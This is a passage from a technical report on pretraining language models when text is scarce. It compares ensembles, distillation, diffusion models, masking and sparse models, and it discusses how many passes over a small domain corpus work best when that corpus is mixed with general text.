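An ensemble is a group of models that make predictions together. Kim and colleagues trained several models of the same size on the same 200 million tokens, each with different starting values and a different text order. They then averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Three models with 300 million parameters each had a combined loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. The fitted loss for an unlimited number of models was 3.34.

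The best training settings for a single model were not the best for members of a large ensemble. The limit on the ensemble's loss fell to 3.27 when each member made twice as many passes with half the weight decay. A single 300-million-parameter model trained that way did worse on its own, with a loss of 3.71 compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. Overfitting does less harm in an ensemble because averaging cancels some of the members' separate errors.

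Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that text offers many clues to the same prediction, and that one model tends to rely on only some of them. Models trained separately pick up different clues. In an early experiment, the team trained ten models jointly as one system, which beat a single model by only 0.02. This small gain fits the theory.

Using larger members helped further. The next table compares the recipes for 200 million tokens. Values marked "about" are this report's calculations from the team's fitted laws.

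| Recipe | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay 0.1 | 3.75 | 1× | Trained |
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, tuned weight decay | About 3.46 | 2.09× | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited members with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | About 3.7× | Extrapolated |
| Five members with 1.4 billion parameters | About 3.26 | 3.75× | Trained |
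| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17× | Extrapolated |

The headline figure, that the best recipe needs 5.17 times less text for the same loss, is therefore an unreachable limit. It comes from fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves, using only four model sizes and ensembles of at most five members. The trained ensemble's figure of 3.75 times less text is safer. Both figures use a baseline with poorly chosen weight decay. Ensembling has about half as large an advantage over a well-tuned single model.

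The team repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for the three recipes fell at nearly the same rate, which suggests the savings would persist for larger corpora. However, 1.6 billion tokens is less than a quarter of Kocur's corpus.

Training takes little compute in absolute terms. Eight passes with the 1.4-billion-parameter model take about 1.3×10^19 FLOPs, or 11 hours on a single GPU at the pace assumed in the first section. Training five such models for 16 passes each would take four to five days on the same GPU, and roughly 10,000 times the compute of a single Chinchilla-style run on 200 million tokens. The greater drawback is that every member has to run each time someone uses the ensemble, so using five members takes five times as much compute as using one.

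### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger model or an ensemble, the teacher, so that only the small model has to be run afterwards. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, with a combined loss of 3.32, as the teacher. These models generated 10 billion tokens of text without a prompt. The team then trained a new 300-million-parameter student on nine parts generated text to one part real text, with 16 passes over the real text.

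The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model, with one eighth of the ensemble's parameters. Its loss was also lower than 3.43, the limit for a single model trained on the real text alone.

Distillation also worked with a single teacher the same size as the student. The teacher had a loss of 3.71 and the student 3.43. The student needed the real text too, since training only on generated text gave a loss of 4.07. Generated text gives the student billions of varied examples of what the teacher learned, so the student can train without repeating the real text as often. It does not add facts that were missing from the corpus.

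Training eight teachers, generating the text and training the student took about 27 times as much compute as training a single tuned 300-million-parameter model. The student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. This method could suit a hospital that wants a small model on its own hardware and can pay for one larger training run. The team tested distillation only with 300-million-parameter students and 200 million tokens of real text.

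The models with lower loss also scored better on three tests of everyday and scientific knowledge. The best ensemble beat the best model with ordinary weight decay by an average of 9%, and the distilled student beat an ordinary model of the same size by about 7%.

### Diffusion language models

In 2025, several researchers proposed switching to diffusion language models, which learn to restore missing text. Training replaces a random share of each passage's tokens, from none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model learns to recover them from the text on both sides. To write, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several rounds, often re-masking and revising some of its guesses.

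*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, make better use of repeated text than ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token. Jinjie Ni and colleagues made a similar claim the same year. One proposed explanation is that different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model has less opportunity to memorise the text.

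Both comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports what happened with stronger weight decay, for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Model | Loss with weight decay 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With weak regularisation, the diffusion model performed much better than the autoregressive model. Strong weight decay improved both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The autoregressive model's reported loss was then 0.06 lower, but it may not be the better model, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. Results were similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

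In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of masking separately from the rest of the diffusion method. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model began to overfit after about 28 passes, but a model that predicted the next token from randomly masked text did not. It averaged 48.0% on six language tests, nearly matching the full diffusion model's 48.1%, while the ordinary model averaged 46.8%.

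Ordinary models with simpler regularisation did even better, averaging 50.0% with a weight decay of 0.5 and 51.3% with 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Gao and colleagues tested only one size of model, but their results support the conclusion from the weight-decay comparison that most of the diffusion advantage came from regularisation.

Diffusion models also take more compute to train and run. Earlier work cited in the 2025 paper found that they may need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models when trained on their text only once. In use, a standard diffusion model has to process the whole passage in each round and, unlike an ordinary model, cannot store and reuse its work on earlier tokens. A developer with a small corpus can get much of the benefit of diffusion by regularising an ordinary model properly.

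### Masked and altered text in ordinary models

Random masks can still help a little after weight decay has done its work. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proposes masked-input regularisation, which trains an ordinary model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked:

$$\text{training loss} = L(\text{intact text}) + \lambda_m\,L(\text{masked text})$$

The model predicts the next token in both cases, and λ_m sets the weight given to the masked copy. The method roughly doubles the compute for each training step, but the finished model works the same way as an ordinary one and needs the same compute to run.

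With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay, the masks lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and for all five random seeds. The reduction grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The method also worked on computer code without new tuning.

The largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so the increase is weak evidence of better reading ability. Scores on the other tests changed little.

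To express the gain as an amount of text, the researchers needed a formula for models whose settings they had tuned to each corpus. They trained five sizes of model on four sizes of corpus and proposed a law called SoftQ:

$$L = E + \left(a\,N^{-\rho} + b\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

If the Chinchilla formula used unique tokens U for its text term, it would predict that every model benefits equally from a larger corpus. In the experiments, large models benefited more, because a small model cannot use all the information in even a small corpus. SoftQ reproduces this pattern by placing model size and corpus size inside the same bracket, and ρ controls how sharply the limit shifts between the two. When fitted to corpora of 100 to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses for 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. It also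 fitted the runs by Kim and colleagues better than the Chinchilla form did.

The SoftQ formula predicts that a larger model never does worse, while the one in *Practical Scaling Laws* predicts a best model size for any finite corpus. Both formulas can fit their own data because the SoftQ runs had weight decay tuned for each combination of model and corpus, whereas the 2023 runs used to test the other formula kept it at 0.1.

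According to the SoftQ estimate, masked-input regularisation has the same effect as multiplying the amount of unique text by about 1.3, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. This estimate compares the limits for infinitely large models. The improvement measured for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a corpus of 100 million tokens is smaller, equivalent to about 8% more text on the same limiting curve.

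Masks are one of several ways to vary the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared others on a model with 150 million parameters and 75 million tokens:

| Change to the training text or task | Lowest loss | Pass at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
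| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, read half backwards and sometimes predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Some methods interfered with each other when combined. Replacing 15% of tokens while also predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than unmodified training, probably because the replacements removed context needed for the harder predictions. With only 5% replaced and half the passages reversed, the methods worked together.

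The best combination needed about four times as many passes as ordinary training, and so about four times the compute, but the trained model takes no more compute to run. Its gain of 0.21 looks much larger than the gain from masked-input regularisation. However, Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, so their ordinary model had little protection against overfitting. Much of the gain might disappear with stronger weight decay, as the diffusion advantage did.

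### Sparse models

Xue and colleagues found, with a single mixture-of-experts model, that overfitting depends on all the parameters, not only those active for each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested this more widely, with up to 1 billion active and 8.5 billion total parameters. They kept the number of training tokens fixed and replaced increasing amounts of fresh text with repeated text.

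Ordinary models began to lose quality at eight passes, and mixtures of experts at four. The mixtures were still better than ordinary models up to 16 passes, but were worse at 32. Repetition affected an ordinary model with 200 million parameters about as much as it affected mixtures with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although the mixtures used only 80 million for each token. This supports counting all of a mixture's parameters, not just those used for each token, when the corpus is small.

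Each mixture-of-experts model has a router that assigns tokens to experts. These assignments settled early in training, so each expert kept seeing the same small part of the corpus. Dropout greatly reduced overfitting without making the router more flexible, so Jha and colleagues put more weight on what the experts learn than on the fixed assignments as a possible cause. With repetition, the model came to depend more on individual experts, and dropout reduced this dependence.

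With enough dropout, mixtures of experts beat ordinary models even beyond 64 passes, though neither matched models trained on fresh text. High dropout made results worse when the text was repeated little. Dropout adds almost no compute and is switched off when the model is in use, but a mixture of experts still needs enough memory for all its parameters.

Weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 made no clear difference in these experiments. This is consistent with the results for ordinary models, where Kim and colleagues needed values of 0.8 to 3.2. Nobody has yet reported whether weight decay that strong works as well for mixtures of experts.

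Dynamic sparse training produces another kind of sparse model, which responds differently to repetition. This method sets most of the network's connections to zero, then regularly removes the weakest remaining ones and tries new ones at random. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 such models and ordinary ones on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. In their fit of the effective-data formula, R* was 4.4 for ordinary models and 6.9 for models with half their connections at zero. Sixteen passes would then be worth about 5.3 passes of fresh text for the ordinary models and 7.1 for the sparse ones.

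The two kinds of sparsity differ in how many parameters can store information. A mixture of experts can store it in all its experts, including inactive ones, while a dynamic sparse model has only its non-zero connections at any moment, which may be why it overfits less. The effective-data formula cannot represent rising loss, though, so the fit may overstate the benefit of many passes.

The team also reports that sparse models can match ordinary ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. That count leaves out operations on zeros, but ordinary GPUs are poor at skipping zeros scattered through a network. The saving in time and money could therefore be much smaller, both in training and in use. The fit covered models equivalent to ordinary ones of up to 1.92 billion parameters, with checks up to 7.68 billion.

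### Costs and tested scale

Most of these methods require more compute during training but the same amount when the model is used, so they suit a developer who has plenty of compute but little text. The table lists the methods that can be added to an ordinary model and includes diffusion for comparison.

| Method | Training compute | Cost of use | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Unchanged per step, plus trial runs to tune it | Unchanged | 2.5 billion parameters on 500 million unique tokens; 1.4 billion on 1.6 billion |
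| Ensemble | Multiplied by the number of members | Multiplied by the number of members | Five models with 1.4 billion parameters, 1.6 billion unique tokens |
| Distillation from eight models | About 27 times one tuned run | Unchanged | 300-million-parameter student, 200 million unique tokens |
| Masked-input regularisation | About double | Unchanged | 1.4 billion parameters, 400 million unique tokens |
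| Best combination of altered text | About four times, through extra passes | Unchanged | 150 million parameters, 75 million unique tokens |
| Diffusion | Up to 16 times in single-pass training | Several rounds over each passage | In the replies, 664 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens and 600 million on 3 billion |

The gains in this table cannot be multiplied, because several methods reduce the same overfitting. Only ensembling, distillation and masked-input regularisation have shown a gain over a single model with well-tuned weight decay. A developer with a small corpus should therefore tune weight decay first and compare any other method with that result.

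## Mixing a small domain corpus with general text

The training methods described so far restrain overfitting while the model reads nothing but the scarce corpus. A developer can also mix that corpus with general text, which is plentiful enough to need no repetition. The model then trains from scratch on the mixture, and only the domain text repeats. If h is the domain share, D the total number of training tokens and U the number of unique domain tokens, the number of passes over the domain text is

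$$R = \frac{hD}{U}$$

If a model trains on 100 billion tokens in total and the domain corpus contains 1 billion, a 15% domain share requires 15 passes over the corpus, and a 50% share requires 50.

With general text mixed in, the length of the training run no longer depends on the size of the domain corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, 1 billion domain tokens used once would support a model of 50 million parameters, while the 100-billion-token mixture supports one of 5 billion. Whether the larger model is better at the domain depends on how many passes over the domain text are possible before it overfits, and on how much it learns from the general text.

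### Up to 20 passes over the domain text

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, by Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple, reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed scarce text with general text, using models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the scarce text was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, and the general text was English. The models were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and the team looked for the share of German in the mix that gave the lowest loss on unseen German text. Using French, Swahili or mathematical web pages as the scarce text gave similar results.

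The best number of passes rose as training went on and reached 15 to 20, well above the limit of about four that developers often assume for a corpus used alone. Overfitting depended on the number of passes, so a domain share that was safe with a large German corpus could be harmful with a small one. Sedova and colleagues attribute this higher tolerance for repetition to the constant supply of new English text, which acts as a regulariser.

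Twenty passes made the best use of a small corpus, but they were not as good as new text. The loss levelled off for models with limited German, while models with unlimited German kept improving. When German was unlimited, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss, so the English text helped only because the limited German text had to be repeated.

Larger models began to overfit after fewer passes, but they still reached a lower German loss than smaller models trained on the same number of tokens. That comparison favours large models because they use more compute for each token. On seven tests translated into German, the 539-million-parameter model averaged 38.8% with 50 million German tokens, about the same as the 101-million-parameter model's 38.6% with 1 billion. If both models used their full token budgets, the larger one took about 28 times as much compute. A small corpus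 therefore limits model size less when it is mixed with general text, provided the developer has enough compute to train on that text.

The best number of passes also seems to carry over between model sizes when the tokens per parameter stay the same. For 50 million German tokens, the best share of German text in the mix was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. If those shares refer to the end of each run, both models made about 20 passes over the German text. The larger model's true best could be higher, because 20 passes was roughly the most the team tested for it on this corpus.

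### A scaling law for mixtures

Sedova and colleagues turned these results into a formula for choosing the domain share. It discounts repeated domain tokens in the same way as the effective-data formula, then adds the general tokens at full value:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)D + \tau\,U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

The constant τ is the value of a new domain token, measured in general tokens, for predicting domain text. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. For a model of fixed size, the domain loss is then

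$$L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

E is the loss that remains however much text the model reads, and A and α set how quickly the loss falls with more effective data. The last term is a penalty proportional to the domain share. A version for models of different sizes is

$$L = E + \frac{K}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{B\,N^{\delta}}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

Here K/N^β is the usual size penalty. The factor N^δ increases the penalty for a shortage of effective data as the model grows, because larger models overfit faster.

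The formula gives a simple reason why mixtures favour many passes. Without the γh term, the best share is the one at which another repeated domain token is worth exactly as much as another general token. This happens after

$$R = 1 + R^{*}\ln\tau$$

passes. If R* were 15, as in the 2023 fit for text trained alone, and a new domain token were worth three general ones, the best number would be about 17. The expression contains neither the length of the run nor the size of the corpus, so any effect of those on the best number of passes has to come from the γh term.

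To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first half of each training run and used it to predict the second half. The table shows how much of the variation in loss the formula explained (R², weighted towards runs with heavy repetition), compared with a formula that counts every repeat as new. The last column shows how far the recommended domain share typically was from the best one.

| Scarce text | R², this formula | R², repeats counted as new | Typical error in the domain share |
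|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.78 | Factor of 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 | Factor of 1.3 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 | Factor of 1.3 |
| High-quality web pages | 0.71 | 0.14 | Factor of 3 |

Small errors in the share can still waste many training tokens. In the median case, a developer who followed the formula could have reached the same loss with 26% fewer tokens by using the best share throughout. In the worst tenth of cases, the developer could have used at least 76% fewer. When repeats were counted as new, the median waste was 88%.

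The formula is less reliable for a model larger than those used to fit it. On the largest model, the typical waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German. For French and Swahili it was at least 94%, mostly because the formula gave shares outside the range the team had tested at that size, and these counted as complete failures.

A developer also cannot use the formula to decide when to stop training. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, point out that if the domain share stays fixed, a longer run always increases D_eff, so the predicted loss always falls. But in the Apple runs themselves, the German loss rose again after too many passes. The formula is useful for choosing a domain share once the developer has fixed the run length.

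Sedova and colleagues also tried two scarce domains at once, with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and 500 million of scientific papers in a 30-billion-token run. They applied the single-domain formula to each domain separately, which gave 35 passes over Wikipedia (about 12% of the run) and 17 over the papers (about 28%). This mixture beat the best one found by a search that kept the two domains' shares proportional to corpus size. The exact pass counts mattered little, since a wide range of them did as well as the best mixture would with 10% less compute.

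### Why another team found about five passes

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance recommend far fewer passes. They mixed web text with one specialist corpus at a time. Loss on unseen domain text was lowest after 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and for medical text. The size of the corpus had almost no effect on these numbers.

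| | Sedova and colleagues (German) | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domain corpus | 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the same for every model size | 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training tokens |
| Passes tested | From below 1 to above 30 | 1 to 7 |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 100 | A constant above 100 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Muon |
| Dropout | None | 10%, in the attention layers |
| Where the team read the loss | Along each run | At the end of each run |
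| Best number of passes | Up to 15–20 | 3–6 |

Li and colleagues tested at most seven passes, but the loss had already started to rise within that range, so the limit does not explain their lower figures.

The size of the corpus relative to the run probably explains more. Fifty million German tokens are 0.5% of the 10 billion tokens that the smallest Apple model was trained on, so 20 passes still left 90% of the run for English. A corpus one-tenth the size of the run would fill it after ten passes. The results are closer where the two designs overlap. In the Apple experiments with Wikipedia and scientific papers, the two corpora together equalled 6% of the training tokens at the 10-billion-token point, and about six passes were best when the shares were proportional to corpus size. With corpora totalling 0.4% of a 30-billion-token run, about 30 passes were best.

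The finding that corpus size hardly matters therefore comes from a narrow range. Li and colleagues varied the corpus only fourfold relative to the run, while the German corpora varied twentyfold even without changing the model size. If a hospital has 50 million tokens of clinical notes and can train on 50 billion tokens in total, its corpus is 0.1% of the run, far below any proportion in the Tsinghua and ByteDance experiments.

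The two teams also seem to disagree about how model size affects the best number of passes, but here they changed different things. When Li and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed, larger models did best with fewer passes, as in the Apple runs. When they increased the training tokens and the corpus in proportion to the model, larger models did best with slightly more passes. They suggest finding a safe number of passes on a small model and using it for a large model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The German runs support this, since models of 101 million and 539 million parameters both did best at about 20 passes, even with the same German corpus.

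Both sets of figures may be too high for ordinary training. In both studies, the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, whereas most developers lower it towards the end. Li and colleagues compared several schedules and found that the earlier the rate began to fall, the fewer passes the model could make before its loss rose. They suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low.

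### Predictable text and repetition

In the runs by Li and colleagues, domains with a lower loss could be repeated more times. The correlation between a domain's lowest loss and its best number of passes was −0.94. They explain this with a simplified model, a linear regression in which each example contains one fact and some facts are much rarer than others. The model's error comes from facts it has no room for, facts it has not yet learned, and random noise it has learned. More passes reduce the error from unlearned facts but increase the error from noise. Text with less noise can therefore be repeated more often before the harm exceeds the benefit. The regression contains no general text, though, so it does not describe a mixture directly.

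Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite for models trained on a single source, which overfitted more when the source had lower entropy, and most of all on code. Both findings could hold for many kinds of text, because entropy reflects only how often each token appears, while the loss measures how predictable each token is from the tokens before it. But the findings conflict on code, which could be repeated slightly more times in the mixture than Wikipedia or medical text.

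The general text may account for the difference, since adding web pages could reduce how much code the model memorises. Nobody has tested the same code corpus with and without general text in one set of runs. The correlation of −0.94 is also based on only four kinds of text, which differ in much more than their loss. The mathematics corpus, for example, is in two languages and includes worked solutions. Neither loss nor entropy is therefore a safe guide to a corpus of contracts or clinical notes.

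Li and colleagues also compared repeated text with new text at the same domain share. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text raised the loss only slightly. For Wikipedia, two passes did little harm, but more than two raised the loss sharply. Collecting extra text therefore helps a developer more when the corpus resembles an encyclopedia than when it resembles a set of exercises.

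### Why small pilot runs mislead

Developers usually choose a mixture by trying several domain shares in short pilot runs. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this can fail badly when the domain corpus is small. They mixed web text with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, and planned a full run of 3.74 billion tokens. A model trained only on WikiText would make two passes over it in a pilot one sixteenth as long, but 32 passes in the full run.

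For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mix in the short pilot was WikiText with no web text. In the full run, the best mix was 15% WikiText, or about five passes over it. The results differed because the pilot matched the full run's shares of WikiText but not its numbers of passes.

The correction is to shrink the corpus along with the run. If the pilot uses one sixteenth of the training tokens and one sixteenth of the domain text, then

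$$R = \frac{h\,(D/16)}{U/16} = \frac{hD}{U}$$

and every share means the same number of passes as in the full run. With this change, the pilot came within 10 percentage points of the best share for WikiText, and within 15 for a similar corpus of medical abstracts from PubMed. Without it, the errors were 85 and 70 points. Each pilot run takes about 6% of the full run's tokens, though a developer has to make one for every share tested.

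Developers can also keep the whole corpus, run pilots of different lengths and extrapolate the trend. Extrapolating from two lengths was about as accurate for the largest model as the single corrected pilot, but used about three times as many tokens. Extrapolating from four lengths was more accurate, but the pilots for each share together used nearly as many tokens as the full run.

The correction failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. This model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and one sixteenth of the corpus contained too little distinct text for that many passes. Zhou and colleagues found that the correction beat an uncorrected pilot of the same length for models with at least 124 million parameters.

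This small model also complicates the comparison between 5 and 20 passes. WikiText made up 3% of its run, and the model was trained on about 125 tokens per parameter, close to the conditions in which Li and colleagues found 3 to 4 passes best for Wikipedia. The size of the corpus relative to the run therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Model size, the text itself and the training settings could all contribute, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

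Pilot runs can also be misleading when the planned model is larger. Wang and Kanamori fixed the domain share at 80% and the corpus at 100 million tokens, so more passes also meant a longer run. For text derived from Wikipedia, the best number of passes tested was 48 for a model with 35 million parameters, 32 for 50 million and 24 for 80 million. With 520 million parameters, the best was 8 for PubMed articles and 12 for court judgments. Reusing the best numbers from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss by 0.85 for PubMed and 2.49 for the judgments, and the longer runs would have used more compute.

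These numbers are still higher than the earlier results for training on unmixed text would suggest. Chai and Xiong's fitted rule gives about two passes for a model with 520 million parameters and 100 million tokens of text. General text was only a fifth of the mixture, so some of the difference probably comes from weight decay, which Wang and Kanamori used and Chai and Xiong did not.

Wang and Kanamori propose a shortlist instead of a single prediction. For each number of passes, they measured how far the loss exceeded the best loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. They fitted a straight line to these gaps against the logarithm of model size, extended it to 520 million parameters and kept the three most promising numbers of passes. The shortlists were 4, 8 and 12 for PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 for court judgments, and both included the best number measured. Running the small models and the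 three candidates would take about 66% less compute than trying all seven options at the larger size.

They also fitted a simple formula in which the loss has one part that falls with repetition and one that rises:

$$L = A_N + \frac{B}{\sqrt{R}} + P\,N\,R \qquad R_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{B}{2PN}\right)^{2/3}$$

A_N is a separate constant for each model size, and B and P are the same for all sizes. Fitted to the small models, the formula predicted that the best number of passes at 200 million parameters would be 9.7 for PubMed and 11.4 for court judgments. The measured best numbers were 11 and 12. For a corpus of formal mathematics and code, it predicted 4 passes at 520 million parameters, but 8 gave a lower loss. The formula implies that a model four times larger needs only 40% as many passes. This seems to overstate the fall over longer jumps in size, so the shortlist is safer.

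### Mixing several grades of text

A corpus may contain text of several grades, such as edited articles, ordinary reports and forum posts. A developer can repeat the best grade or use more of the weaker ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, give a formula for this choice. The ByteDance team sorted web pages into six grades with automatic quality scores and estimated how much information a model gets from each:

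$$I = \sum_{d} f_d\,U_d\,\log D\left(1 - e^{-\lambda R_d/\log D}\right) \qquad L = 3.74\,I^{-0.044}$$

For grade d, U_d is the number of unique tokens used and R_d is the number of passes. The density f_d is the value of a token, and in the fit a token from each grade is worth about 40% as much as one from the grade above. The rate λ increases with model size, so a larger model gains more from its first passes and less from later ones. The loss L comes from scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

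The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the loss for other mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. This is by far the largest-scale test in this section. But the errors are small partly because the loss varies little between mixtures. For 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, so the formula ranks mixtures well but not perfectly.

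Liu and colleagues used it to search for the best mixtures from a source of 500 billion tokens. Converted into passes, their recommendations are:

| Model | Training tokens | Share from the best 5% of the text | Passes over the best 5% | Passes over the next 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 300 billion | 76% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 | 7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 300 billion | 55% | 7 | 1.8 |
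| 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 | 5 |

The pattern matches the Apple results, in which longer runs favour more passes and larger models favour fewer. Most of these mixtures are predictions, but the team trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on one of them, and that mixture beat the standard ones they compared it with. The search required each grade to have at least as large a share as the grade below it. In the two mixtures for 1 trillion tokens, the two best grades have almost equal shares, so without this rule the recommended mixtures might have used fewer passes over the best text. The formula has no term for overfitting, and nobody has tested it on a specialist domain.

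### Damage to general ability

A specialist model usually needs ordinary language skills too, and repeated text can weaken them. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) that repeating a small part of the training text could make a model surprisingly worse on text it had not seen. The harm was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. Repetition disproportionately damaged the internal mechanisms that help a model generalise, such as induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text.

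In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from repeated data as lost compute. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small set of documents repeated up to thousands of times. The most harmful number of repeats raised the loss by 1% to 4%. For the largest model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the most harmful combination was a set of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 150 times. A model trained without repeats would have reached the same loss with a third less compute.

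The damage peaks because a repeated set of documents does much harm only when it is both influential and hard to memorise. A large set repeated a few times behaves almost like new text. A model can memorise a tiny set repeated thousands of times with little effect on what else it learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so the peak does not depend on the details of language models.

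The most damaging number of repeats fell almost in proportion to model size:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this would be about eight repeats, well within the range that developers use for domain text. But that model is 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and the team warns against treating the trend as exact for very large models. The estimate of lost compute is also rough, because it depends on a curve with three constants fitted to six runs.

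Chai and Xiong measured smaller numbers of repeats. When half of a 1.2-billion-parameter model's training tokens came from a subset repeated eight times, the loss rose by 0.022 bits per byte on web text and 0.027 on code. Two repeats cost at most 0.004 at any size. For 45-million-parameter models and up to 32 repeats, the cost followed

$$\text{cost} \propto f^{1.63}\,z_{\text{sub}}^{0.53}$$

Here f is the fraction of training tokens from the subset, and z_sub is z calculated for the subset alone. A smaller subset has a higher z_sub, so for the same number of repeats, halving f cuts the penalty from repetition by about half. The penalties were about a quarter of those calculated with the formula for a fully repeated corpus.

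The two studies seem to disagree about large models. In one, the rise in loss from eight repeats on web text shrank by a third as models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the other, the worst-case share of compute wasted rose from 19% to 33% between 34 million and 344 million parameters. Part of the disagreement comes from the different units. A larger model is on a flatter part of its loss curve, so even a smaller rise in loss can represent a larger share of its compute.

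In both studies, the repeated text was of the same kind as the text it replaced, so it added no new subject matter, and any new text would have been better. A domain corpus does add new subject matter, and a few passes over it seem to do little harm to performance on other text. When Li and colleagues replaced new mathematics with mathematics repeated two or four times, the loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed. Wang and Kanamori found that the loss on general text kept falling even after the loss on the domain had begun to rise.

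General ability suffers more clearly when domain text replaces general text. In the Apple runs, the 101-million-parameter model's average on seven English tests fell from 43.7% to 39.7% as the German corpus grew and the best German share rose with it. The 539-million-parameter model still scored 48.6% at its highest German share. A developer who wants to protect general ability should therefore keep the domain share moderate and avoid repeating a few documents, such as a glossary or style guide, a hundred times.

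### When the domain share is too low

A very low domain share can also cause problems. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning facts from a mixture can depend on a threshold. According to Li and colleagues' summary, a model may learn a fact-rich domain only once the domain's share exceeds a critical value, and more training below that value may not help. A likely reason is that a model has limited capacity, and storing a rare fact lowers its total loss less than learning a common pattern does.

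The threshold matters most in very long runs. One billion domain tokens repeated 15 times make up 15% of a run of 100 billion tokens, but only 0.15% of a run of 10 trillion. Keeping the share at 15% in the longer run would take 1,500 passes. A developer could therefore stay within every limit on repetition and still train a model that learns few of the facts in the corpus.

The mixture laws do not show the threshold domain share at which a model starts to learn facts from the domain corpus, because their predicted loss changes smoothly with that share. The average loss can also improve when a model learns only a field's vocabulary and style. Pilot runs can mislead too, since the threshold depends on model size, and a small model may miss facts that a larger one would learn at the same share. Developers can check whether the trained model has learned the facts by asking about specific ones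 that appear only in the domain corpus.

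## Starting from an existing general model

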